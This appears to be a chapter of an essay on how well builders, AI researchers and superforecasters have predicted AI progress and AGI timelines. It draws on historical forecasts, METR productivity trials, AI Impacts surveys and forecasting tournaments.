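People who think AI will succeed soon are more likely to make a career of it, so the experts whom journalists and survey teams consult would lean towards early dates even if each of them reasoned carefully. When AI Impacts compared AGI researchers with other AI researchers, the AGI researchers gave earlier dates. It estimated that drawing forecasts from such optimistic groups makes the median about two decades earlier. It also expected public statements to skew early by less than a decade, because bold short-term predictions are more likely to be published. But the comparison can't rule out that AGI researchers give earlier dates because they have thought harder about the question. The two-decade estimate also dates from 2015. A correction of that size may have made sense for someone who then predicted 2040, but it would be odd to apply it to someone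 who now predicts 2029 and can point to what the models already do.

Tests don't support some of the proposed biases. One is the Maes-Garreau law, the idea that people predict great technologies will arrive shortly before their own deaths, in time to benefit them. AI Impacts concluded that this bias probably has no substantial effect on AI predictions.

Money and reputation may influence company leaders who predict that AGI will arrive early. Sarma and colleagues point out that optimistic forecasts attract funding and talent, and that researchers at the leading companies have an incentive to emphasize how much AI already contributes to their work. Tetlock similarly notes that a television guest who confidently predicts a coup gets more airtime than one who expects little to happen. Incentives can also favor later dates. A company that fears regulation may want to play down how fast its systems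 are improving, and a professor may lose more standing from a failed prediction of AGI than from having been too cautious. Because incentives could explain both early and late dates, their influence is hard to test. A partial check is to look at forecasters who don't work for AI companies, and some of them also predict early dates. The AI Futures Project's dates are among the earliest, although a small forecasting group also gains attention by naming an early date.

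A researcher who has spent twenty years on an alternative to LLMs has reason to hope that LLMs will stall, and may give too much weight to signs of it. This should make their AGI forecasts later. Yet LeCun and Chollet, two of the best-known critics of LLMs, have given dates within about a decade. If loyalty to another method affects their judgement, it seems to affect their view of how AGI will arrive more than their view of when.

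Daily contact with failures should also push developers' forecasts later. Before the public sees a finished product, its developers have spent months watching it crash, loop and misread instructions. They may mistake faults that the next version will fix for fundamental ones. The AI Impacts survey results published in September 2026 are consistent with this, since researchers had expected AI to solve a famous mathematical problem decades later than it did. But the results are weak evidence that contact with failures caused the error, because people without that contact were surprised too.

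A large AI project also divides its work so finely that few people see the whole. Someone who trains models to write code has watched progress on tasks that a computer can check, where it has been fastest. Someone who works on robots or screen-reading sees much slower progress. METR found a wide gap between time horizons for software and for visual computer use, so colleagues at one company can have very different impressions of what AI can do. Each engineer could be right about their own part and wrong about AGI, the first by expecting it too soon and the second too late. You can't correct a builder's forecast by adding or subtracting a standard number of years, because the error depends on what the person works on and what they stand to gain.

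### Wright, Rutherford and Fermi

Builders have misjudged their own fields before. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky told two such stories in his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* to show that a breakthrough can feel decades away to the people who are about to make it. People often cite Ernest Rutherford's dismissal of atomic power alongside these two. All three stories have a real basis, but the popular versions simplify them.

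In Yudkowsky's first case, Wilbur Wright told his brother Orville in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before they achieved it. Wilbur told the story himself in a 1908 speech in France and said that he had distrusted his own predictions ever since. The figure of fifty years may not be exact, since other versions of the remark survive, including one in which he said that people would fly but not in his lifetime. A recent failure seems to have influenced his long-range forecast. The brothers had just spent a discouraging summer with a glider that produced far less lift than the published tables had led them to expect. That autumn they built a wind tunnel and measured lift for themselves, and they soon had a much better design.

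Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting in September 1933 that anyone who looked for power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". The experiments he was discussing, which fired particles at atoms, did use far more energy than they released. In some accounts, he limited his claim to the knowledge and equipment of the time. The historian John Jenkin argued in 2011 that Rutherford was less dismissive in private and had warned a senior British official to keep an eye on the subject. The physicist Leo Szilard read a newspaper report of the speech, took it as a challenge and soon conceived the nuclear chain reaction.

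Yudkowsky's second case is Enrico Fermi, who he says was 90% confident in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible. The evidence is Szilard's recollection, quoted in Richard Rhodes's *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* (1986). Fermi called a chain reaction a remote possibility, and when a colleague asked what he meant by remote, he said ten per cent. Within weeks he began experiments to settle the question, and in December 1942 he ran the first self-sustaining reactor. Fermi's 10% gets a poor Brier score of 0.81, but events with a 10% chance sometimes happen, so a single case can't show that his judgement was bad.

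One obvious objection is that Yudkowsky chose cases that fit his point. Nobody has systematically counted how often inventors' predictions were too late, and it is easy to find predictions that were too early. In 1955 Homi Bhabha, a physicist who founded India's nuclear programme, predicted that scientists would learn to control the release of fusion energy within two decades. Seventy years later there is still no commercial fusion power. Yudkowsky's cases do show that a field's leading practitioners can badly misjudge when a breakthrough will come, even one they are about to make, though Szilard was also an expert and was right. But we can't infer from them how often such misjudgments happen, or whether today's AI developers are more like Wright or Bhabha.

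### Developers misjudged AI's effect on their own work

Better evidence comes from an experiment on software developers, because it compared what they believed about AI with what AI actually did for them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial, which METR ran between February and June 2025. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks from large open-source projects, which they had worked on for five years on average. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and the researchers then randomly chose whether to allow AI on it. When AI was allowed, most developers used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude models, and they could ignore the AI when they thought it wouldn't help.

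The tasks took longer with AI, but the developers had expected it to save them time and still believed afterwards that it had. The researchers also asked experts in machine learning and economics to predict the result, and both groups made less accurate predictions than the developers. The last column below applies each percentage to a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

| | Effect of AI on completion time | Minutes with AI |
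|---|---|---|
| Developers' forecast | 24% shorter | 76 |
| Developers' belief afterwards | 20% shorter | 80 |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% shorter | 62 |
| Economists' forecast | 39% shorter | 61 |
| Measured result | 19% longer | 119 |

Kahneman and Klein's conditions may explain why the developers didn't notice. Developers don't do the same task both with and without AI, so ordinary work gives them no feedback on whether AI saves time. The machine-learning experts, who included people from leading AI companies, predicted the outcome no better than the economists did, which is even more directly relevant to AI builders.

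The trial was small and its setting was unusual. The developers knew their code extremely well, the projects had strict quality standards, and fewer than half of the developers had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible reasons for the slowdown and found evidence for five, many of them specific to this kind of work. But when Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) gave 96 Google engineers a complex task for *How much does AI impact development speed?*, they estimated that AI cut the time by about 21%, though with a wide margin of error. So we can't conclude much from the METR trial about whether AI slows programmers down in general, but it is good evidence that they can be wrong about whether it does.

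METR then tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools, starting in August 2025. METR (2026) reports that ten of the original developers now took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new recruits took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both figures are probably underestimates of the time saved, because some developers refused to join rather than work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of those who did join held back some tasks for the same reason. One participant finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably added to the problem.

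In early 2025, the developers wrongly believed that AI was making them about 20% faster. Within the year, METR's central estimate for the developers who returned for the follow-up was close to that figure. With so few people and such wide intervals, the match could be luck. But someone who overestimates a fast-improving technology may be only a few months early, which matters much less for an AGI forecast than getting the direction wrong.

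### What a fourfold speed-up means

Self-reported gains have since become much larger. In early 2026 METR surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median estimate was that AI made them 3 times as fast. Their median estimates of the gain in value were lower, with AI making their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable (METR, 2026). The gap may exist because people use AI for tasks they wouldn't otherwise have bothered with, such as making a nonessential interactive chart. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could check public output for only two, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. The sample was also far from random, and only about 2% of those invited by email took part.

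In March 2026, 130 Anthropic employees answered a similar question about Claude Mythos Preview, then a new model. The Decoder reports that their median estimate was a fourfold increase in output. Anthropic considers the true figure somewhat lower. It also found that its developers were producing eight times as much code as before AI agents, but called this figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain.

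METR (2026) lists several reasons why counting lines of code could overstate how much AI helps researchers. AI may use twice as many lines as a person for the same function. Researchers may enjoy writing code with AI that adds nothing to their research. AI may also speed people up more than twentyfold on minor code that they would never have written before and that is worth only 5% to 20% as much as their normal code. If a researcher who used to write 100 lines a day now writes an extra 300 that are each worth a tenth as much, the number of lines quadruples but their total value rises by only 30%.

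Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers what the fourfold figure would imply if it were true. Anthropic would have to value having the model as much as having every technical employee do four hours' work in each hour, with no loss of quality. The author says this would radically shorten their AGI timeline. But Anthropic estimated that AI was speeding up its research and development as a whole by well under a factor of two. Employees can honestly report a much larger effect on their own output, but research as a whole speeds up less because they still have to wait for the same experiments.

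A builder who mistakes a fourfold rise in personal output for a fourfold rise in research progress will think the feedback loop behind the shortest timelines is well under way and expect AGI too soon. A constant exaggeration would distort forecasts based on the trend less, because if everyone always reported twice the true gain, their answers would still show how fast it was growing.

### Insiders with private data also disagree

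Private information doesn't seem to settle how near AGI is, because accounts of progress at the leading companies differ. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. DeepMind's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate, although Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. A month later, METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI.

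The two companies may have had different experiences, since they use different models and organise their research differently. They may also have measured different things. But DeepMind's account soon seemed to change. In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement (AI that helps to build its successors) a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The News International reported the remarks in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

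The October report and the November interview could both be accurate. Sarma and colleagues note that automation may be needed just to maintain the current pace. Suppose that new ideas are getting harder to find and DeepMind's progress would have slowed by a third without AI. If AI made up the difference, the index would rise as steadily as before, and Kavukcuoglu would be right to call AI a major factor. The effect may also have grown quickly in the autumn, or Kavukcuoglu may have been less careful with a journalist than people are when writing a technical report. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right, because the data they would need, such as records of code changes and experiments, belong to the company.

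### What insiders do know

People who build AI still know things that outsiders don't. They use models months before the public does, and the strongest models at the leading labs are unreleased. They know which experiments failed, something companies rarely publish. They also know how much computing power will come online next year and which training methods the next model will use. An outsider who extrapolates from public benchmarks is working with old data, and the field moves so fast that a few months can matter a great deal.

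This information is more useful the closer AGI is. An insider who sees everything six months early has a head start covering a quarter of the remaining time if AGI is two years away, but less than 2% if it is thirty years away. In the first case, the insider may already have seen the model that determines whether AGI arrives in 2028 or 2032, while in the second, the insider is guessing about later discoveries much as everyone else is. So a builder's opinion deserves more weight on whether AGI will come in the next year or two than on whether it will come by 2040 or 2060. It also deserves more weight when it rests on something specific, such as a jump in an internal test, than on a general feeling that AGI is close.

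People who don't build AI can also have access to private information about it. METR doesn't develop frontier models, but Anthropic let it examine internal data for its November assessment. The independent forecasters who then changed their dates did so in response to evidence that an outside evaluator had checked. Anthropic's leaders had been predicting rapid progress for years, but those predictions had changed the forecasters' dates much less.

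## What became of earlier predictions by AI researchers?

AI researchers have predicted dates for human-level AI since the 1950s, and every date that has passed was too early. In a talk in November 1957, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had written some of the first AI programs, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. A computer first beat a reigning world champion in a match in 1997, thirty years after their deadline. In *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), Simon made the much broader prediction that machines "will be capable, within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do". That is roughly HLMI without the condition about cost, and its deadline was 1985.

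Marvin Minsky was just as confident, writing in a 1967 textbook that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm". In November 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as expecting "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. Minsky later said that *Life* had misquoted him, but a common answer from other AI researchers the magazine asked was fifteen years, which also proved wrong.

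More carefully worded predictions didn't do much better. The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine" was more likely than not to be built in the twentieth century. None was, so a forecast of 50% would have earned a better Brier score.

Early AI researchers had some reason to expect that machines would soon do what any child can, because their programs had proved theorems in logic, which educated people find hard. But seeing, walking and following a story turned out to need far more computation and knowledge than logic did.

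These failures show that leading researchers can be wrong by decades, but not that researchers generally predict AGI too early. Until AGI exists, the only forecasts that can be proven wrong are those that predicted it too early. Someone who said in 1970 that AGI was three hundred years away may have made a bigger mistake than Minsky, but nobody can know that yet.

### Ninety-five predictions of human-level AI

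Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala studied such predictions in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). The Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, had commissioned a search for published predictions about AI, which found 257 going back to 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala reduced each of the 95 to a single year, using the midpoint when the prediction was a range, and sorted the predictors into experts and non-experts.

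More than a third of the predictions put human-level AI about 15 to 25 years ahead, regardless of the decade they were made in. AI Impacts quotes the paper's conclusion that expert predictions contradict one another considerably and "are indistinguishable from non-expert predictions and past failed predictions". If so, today's experts may know little more about when human-level AI will arrive than the earlier experts whose predictions failed.

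The comparison between experts and non-experts is now in doubt because AI Impacts reports errors in the analysis. Even if the two groups' predictions did match, that would be weak evidence against the experts, since non-experts may have repeated dates they heard from experts. AI Impacts does agree that older and newer predictions have fairly similar distributions, apart from the very oldest, and treats this as weak evidence that forecasters respond little to new information.

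However, a forecast that stays at 20 years can be reasonable. If AGI depends on a discovery that has a 3.4% chance of arriving in any given year, whatever happened in earlier years, the median wait is 20 years, and it is still 20 years after a decade without the discovery. A sensible forecaster would have said "20 years" in 1970, 1990 and 2010. On these assumptions, the chance of no discovery between 1970 and 2020 is about 18%, so its absence is evidence against them but doesn't refute them.

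A more cynical explanation is the Maes-Garreau law, under which people would predict that AGI will arrive just within their own lifetimes. If so, a 30-year-old who expects to live to 80 should predict AGI in about 50 years, and a 65-year-old with the same expectation should predict it in about 15. Armstrong and Sotala compared predicted dates with the predictors' life expectancies and didn't find this pattern. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, Grace and colleagues similarly found that the time respondents had spent in AI had no significant effect on their forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), although years in the field are only a rough stand-in for age.

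### How researchers scored on the 2016 survey

Published predictions come from people who had a date to announce, and they use many definitions. In a survey, everyone answers the same question. In 2016 AI Impacts asked 352 respondents about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 32 narrow tasks, such as folding laundry, playing Angry Birds and writing a high-school history essay. Respondents estimated how many years it would take for a task to have a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of being feasible. A task counted as feasible when one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year if it chose to.

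In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, Levermore (2023) graded the median answers in February 2023, six and a half years after the survey. He counted only the first five and a half years of each forecast because a lab might need up to a year to build something that was already feasible. To turn each forecast's three dates into one probability, he took the highest probability whose date had passed, or 10% if none had. The table shows how this worked for five of the tasks.

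| Task | Years until 10%, 50%, 90% chance | Probability used | Levermore's verdict | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 1, 3, 5.5 | 90% | Met | 0.01 |
| Fold laundry as well as people do | 2, 5.5, 10 | 50% | Not met | 0.25 |
| Write simple Python programs | 3, 10, 20 | 10% | Met | 0.81 |
| Write a good history essay | 2, 7, 15 | 10% | Not met | 0.01 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam maths contest | 15, 35, 55 | 10% | Not met | 0.01 |

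By this rule, one task (poker) got 90%, seven got 50% and 24 got 10%. The poker forecast added 0.01 to the total error, and each 50% forecast added 0.25 whether or not the task had happened. Of the 24 tasks at 10%, the six that had happened added 0.81 each, and the 18 that had not added 0.01 each. The total is 6.8, and dividing by 32 gives 0.21, the Brier score Levermore reports. Forecasting 50% for every task would have scored 0.25. Another version of his post gives 0.19, but the medians and verdicts he lists produce 0.21.

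Levermore also estimated how many tasks the researchers had expected AI to achieve by then. He used finer probabilities, such as 15% for a task just past its 10% date, and they added up to about 9. He judged that AI had achieved 10. The score worsened to 0.26 or 0.27 (his post gives both figures) when he made every date 1.5 times further away, and to 0.29 when he made every date 1.5 times closer. If the researchers' dates had generally been much too early or much too late, one of these changes should have improved the score.

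They were less good at predicting which tasks AI would do first. AI had done four of the eight tasks they gave at least even odds, and six of the other 24. That shows some skill, but someone who knew only that about 9 of the 32 tasks would be done, and so gave each a 28% chance, would have scored 0.22, almost the same as the researchers. Levermore judges the forecasts more favorably because their score worsened to 0.31 when he randomly swapped them among the tasks. But he did this only once, and the average over all possible swaps is about 0.27.

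Levermore concluded that AI had moved faster than the researchers expected in text and code, and more slowly in games and robotics. The researchers had given at least even odds to four tasks that AI didn't achieve: folding laundry, playing StarCraft, playing Angry Birds and learning Atari games from 20 minutes of play. The six tasks it achieved despite low odds included writing Python, transcribing noisy speech and answering open-ended questions.

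The verdicts are open to dispute, and the score is sensitive to them. Levermore's 90% range for the number of tasks achieved ran from 7 to 15. Changing the verdict from "not met" to "met" on a task the researchers gave a 10% chance worsens the score by 0.025, so two such changes would erase their lead over constant 50% guesses. He also counted only public achievements, and labs may have been able to do more. Using the median makes the researchers look better too, because it hides how widely they disagreed. Levermore couldn't score the generally more cautious respondents who had given probabilities for fixed years, because none of those years had arrived.

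In *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander graded the same survey more simply, by asking whether AI did each task before or after its median date. He counted six early and six late, and called the accuracy "mind-boggling". But he did this before all the median dates had passed. A task with a median date of 2026 could already count as early if AI had done it, but couldn't count as late until 2026 was over. An even split in 2023 was therefore compatible with forecasts that would turn out somewhat too optimistic.

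Ten years after the survey, the median dates for 28 of the 32 tasks have arrived. Language models now write the history essays, translate as well as an untrained bilingual person and read text aloud convincingly. Including those three, AI has done at least 13 of the 28 tasks, and whether it has done several others is debatable. If the medians were well calibrated, we would expect it to have done at least 14, so the forecasts for the first decade hold up reasonably well.

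The more distant dates were too late. The median respondent expected AI to match the best Putnam contestants in 2051, with a 10% chance by 2031. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that a model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam paper, on which the best human score was 90. The median date for AI routinely proving theorems fit for top journals was 2066, but AI was doing this by the autumn of 2026.

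### The 2022 survey dated some tasks after AI had done them

AI Impacts repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 with the same wording. Grace and colleagues kept all the old tasks, even any they thought AI had already achieved, so that the answers would be comparable. The repeated questions produced the results Alexander found most damaging. In 2019 a program called Pluribus had beaten elite professionals at poker, and three judges agreed that it met the poker milestone, but the median respondent in 2022 expected AI to reach it in 2027.

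| Task | Median date given in 2016 | Median date given in 2022 | When AI did it, according to Alexander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Sort unfamiliar images into classes | 2020–21 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Write simple Python programs | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Answer easily googled factual questions | 2021 | 2026–27 | 2022 |
| Write a good history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
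| Explain a game-playing AI's moves | 2026 | 2031 | 2022 |
| Beat the best Angry Birds players | 2020 | 2024 | Not by 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well as people do | 2021–22 | 2027 | Not by 2023 |

Perhaps respondents assumed that nobody would ask about something AI could already do, so they read the question as harder than it was. Alexander tested this explanation by looking at tasks that AI achieved just after the survey. ChatGPT came out about three months later, and the judges ruled that it met five more milestones. Respondents had expected those to take between four and ten years, so confusion over being asked about things AI could already do can't explain the whole error.

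The judges may have been generous to ChatGPT. One of the five milestones was answering factual questions better than an expert with internet access, but the first version of ChatGPT couldn't search the web and often made things up, so a respondent could fairly say it fell short. Stricter judging would make the 2022 respondents look better. Pluribus also won at a table of six, whereas a World Series of Poker tournament can have thousands of entrants.

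Alexander counted nine tasks that came earlier than the 2022 respondents expected and none that came later. None could have come later, because he was writing in 2023 and the earliest median date in the survey was 2024. More significantly, eight of the nine came before the date by which respondents gave them even a 10% chance. If the forecasts were calibrated, only about three of the survey's 32 tasks should have come that early. But five of the eight depended on a single product, so those five were closer to one big surprise than to five separate ones.

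Respondents were also poor at predicting the order in which AI would master the tasks. Alexander puts the correlation between the expected and actual order at 0.1 to 0.2, where 1 would be perfect and 0 no better than chance. They expected AI to master Angry Birds first, but it had not done so when he wrote.

He suspects that many people didn't work out a date but chose a number of years that sounded suitable for a hard problem, and that this number is the same in any year. The writer Charles Platt similarly observed that AGI always seemed to be about thirty years away. If everyone had given the same number of years in both surveys, their predicted dates would have slipped by six years. The median slip was three years, halfway between that and no change in the dates.

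This would explain how similar groups of researchers could seem to forecast well in 2016 and badly in 2022. If AI does a task in 2022, someone who predicted "about six years" in both years will have been right in 2016 and badly wrong in 2022. It also means that the good score for 2016 was probably partly luck.

Forecasts for HLMI followed a different pattern. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* puts the 50% point 37 years away, compared with 45 years in 2016. Six years had passed, so the predicted date stayed about the same, as expected if researchers saw no reason to change their minds. Yet GPT-3 and the first useful coding assistants appeared in those years, so the researchers may have ignored reasons to revise their forecasts.

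### After ChatGPT

Researchers then changed their minds quickly. The 50% date for HLMI moved 13 years closer between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a shift so large that it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The 2023 survey drew on six publication venues instead of two, but Grace and colleagues found that respondents from the new venues held similar opinions to the rest.

The predicted dates for the 32 narrow tasks moved only one year earlier on average; 21 moved earlier and 11 later. This is compatible with the 13-year shift for HLMI because the tasks were much nearer to begin with. If a task was eight years off in 2022 and its date moved one year earlier, it was about six years off in 2023, a quarter less. HLMI went from 37 years off to 24, about a third less. Even after ChatGPT and GPT-4, the researchers were in some ways less optimistic than in 2016. Of 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues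 compared with the first survey, 15 had later dates and only 3 had earlier ones.

The 2023 respondents gave several tasks at least even odds of being feasible by 2028. Grace and colleagues single out three of them, and all three have either happened or come very close, with a year or more to spare:

- **Building a website that takes payments.** The AI receives a specification and must produce the whole site, including secure payment, without further help. Coding agents now handle software projects of this size.
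- **Fine-tuning a language model.** The AI receives a one-sentence instruction and must download an open model and improve its score on a chosen benchmark. Agents did this with small models in PostTrainBench, a test published in late 2025.
- **Faking a new song by a particular artist.** Experienced listeners must be unable to tell it from the real thing. In a 2025 survey for the streaming service Deezer, 97% of 9,000 people couldn't distinguish AI music from human music. Fans who know every Taylor Swift album would be a harder audience, so this one is probable but not proved.

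Some tasks should arrive early even if the forecasts were good, since a 50% date should be too late half the time. But AI has also begun to reach tasks that respondents expected much later. They expected it to take 19 years, until 2042, for AI to carry out a machine-learning study and write it up well enough for a leading conference. In 2025 the company Intology announced that ACL, a leading conference on language processing, had accepted a paper written mostly by its AI system. The paper doesn't quite meet the milestone, because people helped with figures and formatting and the survey allowed no human input, but it would be surprising if AI needed until 2042 to do the rest.

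The researchers' predictions about physical work have held up better so far. They expected it to be 17 years before AI could install the wiring in a new house, and nothing yet suggests that this was far too pessimistic. Their prediction about folding laundry comes true only when a robot can fold as fast as a typical clothing store employee, and most of the robots that companies have shown folding clothes are slower.

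The 1,580 researchers surveyed in December 2024 were far too pessimistic about famous unsolved problems in mathematics. Todd picked out that question because the answer was so far off, so we can't judge the rest of the survey by it. Mathematics is also where AI has most exceeded expectations, so the researchers' forecasts about robots or office work are likely to be less wrong and could be too optimistic.

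### Early or late?

AI researchers have predicted advances both too early and too late, depending on the period and the task. From the 1950s to the 1970s, leading researchers predicted human-level AI decades too early. In 2016, researchers predicted the next several years of progress roughly correctly overall, but their predictions were too early for games and robots and too late for language and code. They were also decades too late on advanced mathematics. Since 2022, most of the errors that can be scored have been predictions that were too late, partly because it takes longer to find out that a prediction was too early.

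No simple correction would have worked throughout. Lengthening researchers' 2022 forecasts by half, because Simon and Minsky had been too optimistic, would have made the errors about language models worse. Halving every forecast now might work well for software but badly for house wiring. HLMI requires both, so a forecast for it can contain opposite errors that partly cancel out. The only HLMI dates from these surveys that have passed are early ones, which respondents considered unlikely. The combined 2016 forecast gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2025, and that year ended without it.

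## Did forecasting specialists predict AI progress better than AI experts?

When superforecasters and AI experts forecast the same AI benchmarks in 2022, both groups greatly underestimated progress, the superforecasters by more. They did worse even though they have practised on many questions with known outcomes and have no career in AI to defend, which should help them avoid some of the errors that AI researchers make. By 2026 the superforecasters may have caught up with the experts.

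### The first benchmark contests

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, paid for forecasts of the best score any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of each of the next four years. Between 60 and 70 people competed for $5,000 in prizes per benchmark on Hypermind, a platform for professional forecasters. Two of the benchmarks were MATH, which contains problems from school mathematics contests, and MMLU, which contains multiple-choice exam questions from high school to postgraduate level. The other two test computer vision, one with videos and the other with photographs altered to cause errors.

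| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Best score by then |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Altered photographs | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results for MATH and MMLU fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. The error on MATH came from a single system, Minerva, which raised the record from about 7% to 50%. Its developers published on the day the question closed. If they had published a day later, the record would still have been about 7% and the forecasters would have looked too optimistic. But their forecast for June 2023 would still have been too low, because they expected 21% and AI reached 69.6%.

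No AI researchers had formally registered forecasts for that first year, but Steinhardt's impression was that they would have done even worse. In 2021 he had one of his doctoral students, Alexander Wei, predict the best MATH score for July 2025. *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* quotes a post in which Wei recalled predicting 30% and thinking everyone else was too optimistic. In July 2025 Wei, by then at OpenAI, announced that one of its models had earned gold-medal marks at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a far harder test than MATH.

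Steinhardt entered the second round himself and describes it in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023). He slightly overestimated progress on MATH and underestimated it on MMLU, but both results were well within the range he expected. He ranked Metaculus users about level with himself, followed by the AI experts in a separate contest, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, then that tournament's superforecasters, and finally the Hypermind forecasters.

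This ranking is weak evidence because Steinhardt was judging his own forecasts and had only two questions. The tournament's participants had predicted scores for 2024, which nobody knew yet, so he compared their predictions with the latest Metaculus forecast. Sarma and colleagues say that machine-learning researchers had improved their calibration by the second year while superforecasters continued to underestimate progress. But we can't tell whether the researchers improved, because we have no recorded forecasts from them in the first year. Steinhardt suggests that researchers had seemed worse that year because he was relying on hallway conversations, and that people think harder when they have to write down a probability and can win money.

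Metaculus has a longer record and has erred in both directions. It ran a tournament with the AI Index, a project that collects statistics about AI, from December 2018 to December 2019. The tournament drew 2,700 predictions on 100 questions. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) gives the average Brier score on the questions resolved by then as 0.146, much better than the uninformed baseline of 0.25. A later count covered 41 yes-or-no questions about AI on the site, most of them looking only a few months ahead. The Brier score on those questions was 0.20, and users had expected about 17 of the developments to happen, but only 11 did.

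The foundation Open Philanthropy commissioned another 111 questions from Metaculus in 2019 and published an analysis of the 69 that had clear answers by June 2023. Overall, the forecasts were neither too high nor too low, but forecasters underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated computing power and the number of research papers. The computing questions relied partly on a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations, so they may be a poor measure of the computing power available for AI. Metaculus users are a mixture of skilled forecasters and people who know about AI, so we can't tell from their record which group forecasts better.

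### The Persuasion Tournament

The most direct comparison comes from the Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and similar subjects. In the procedure described in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first forecast alone, then discussed their forecasts in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organisers then merged each superforecaster team with an expert team, and the merged teams debated the questions and forecast again. Part of the prize money rewards accuracy on questions due to be resolved in 2024 and 2030.

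By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes. They included questions about MATH, MMLU, a gold medal at the IMO, and QuALITY, a benchmark of questions about long passages of text. The table shows the probabilities each group assigned to the results AI achieved, taken from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
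|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the IMO by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts' probabilities were two to four times as high as the superforecasters', but still below 50% on every question. The median expert expected an AI to win gold at the IMO in 2030 and the median superforecaster expected it in 2035, which were five and ten years too late.

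Luck played some part in the timing of the gold medal. The AI systems solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that those five were no harder than problems AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything it had solved. If the exam had included one more hard problem, the systems could have missed gold. But even if that had delayed the gold by a year or two, both groups' forecasts would still have been too late.

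The scoring rule also affects how large the experts' lead looks. If we treat the medal as a yes-or-no question, the experts' 8.6% has a Brier score of 0.84 and the superforecasters' 2.3% has one of 0.95, which are both very poor and fairly close. The gap is much wider in betting odds, at about 11 to 1 against the medal for the experts and 42 to 1 for the superforecasters. A bookmaker who offered the superforecasters' odds would have lost almost four times as much on each winning bet as one who offered the experts'.

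Despite this lead on AI, the experts were no more accurate overall. Across all 38 questions, the gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from chance. The experts' mistakes about climate technology help to explain why:

| Quantity in 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a kilogram of hydrogen made with renewable electricity | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
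| Carbon dioxide captured from the air in a year | 0.32 million tonnes | 0.60 million tonnes | 0.01 million tonnes |

The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology. Their forecasts were more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Their better AI forecasts may therefore come partly from a general optimism about technology that happened to suit the fastest-moving field.

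The AI experts may also have known more about recent results. The superforecasters' early forecasts gave only a 5% chance that the top score on MATH would pass 55% by 2024, even though Minerva reached 50% at about the time they were answering. Steinhardt thinks that they failed to predict Minerva and that some of the AI experts may have heard about it in time. The superforecasters later raised their forecasts for MATH, but not as high as the experts'. If missing recent news was the main problem, superforecasters should do much better if they see the latest results before answering.

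Both groups beat a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. However, neither the typical superforecaster nor the typical expert beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Such rules suit questions about unlikely disasters that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and many of the 38 questions were of these kinds, but assuming no change would have predicted MATH scores very poorly.

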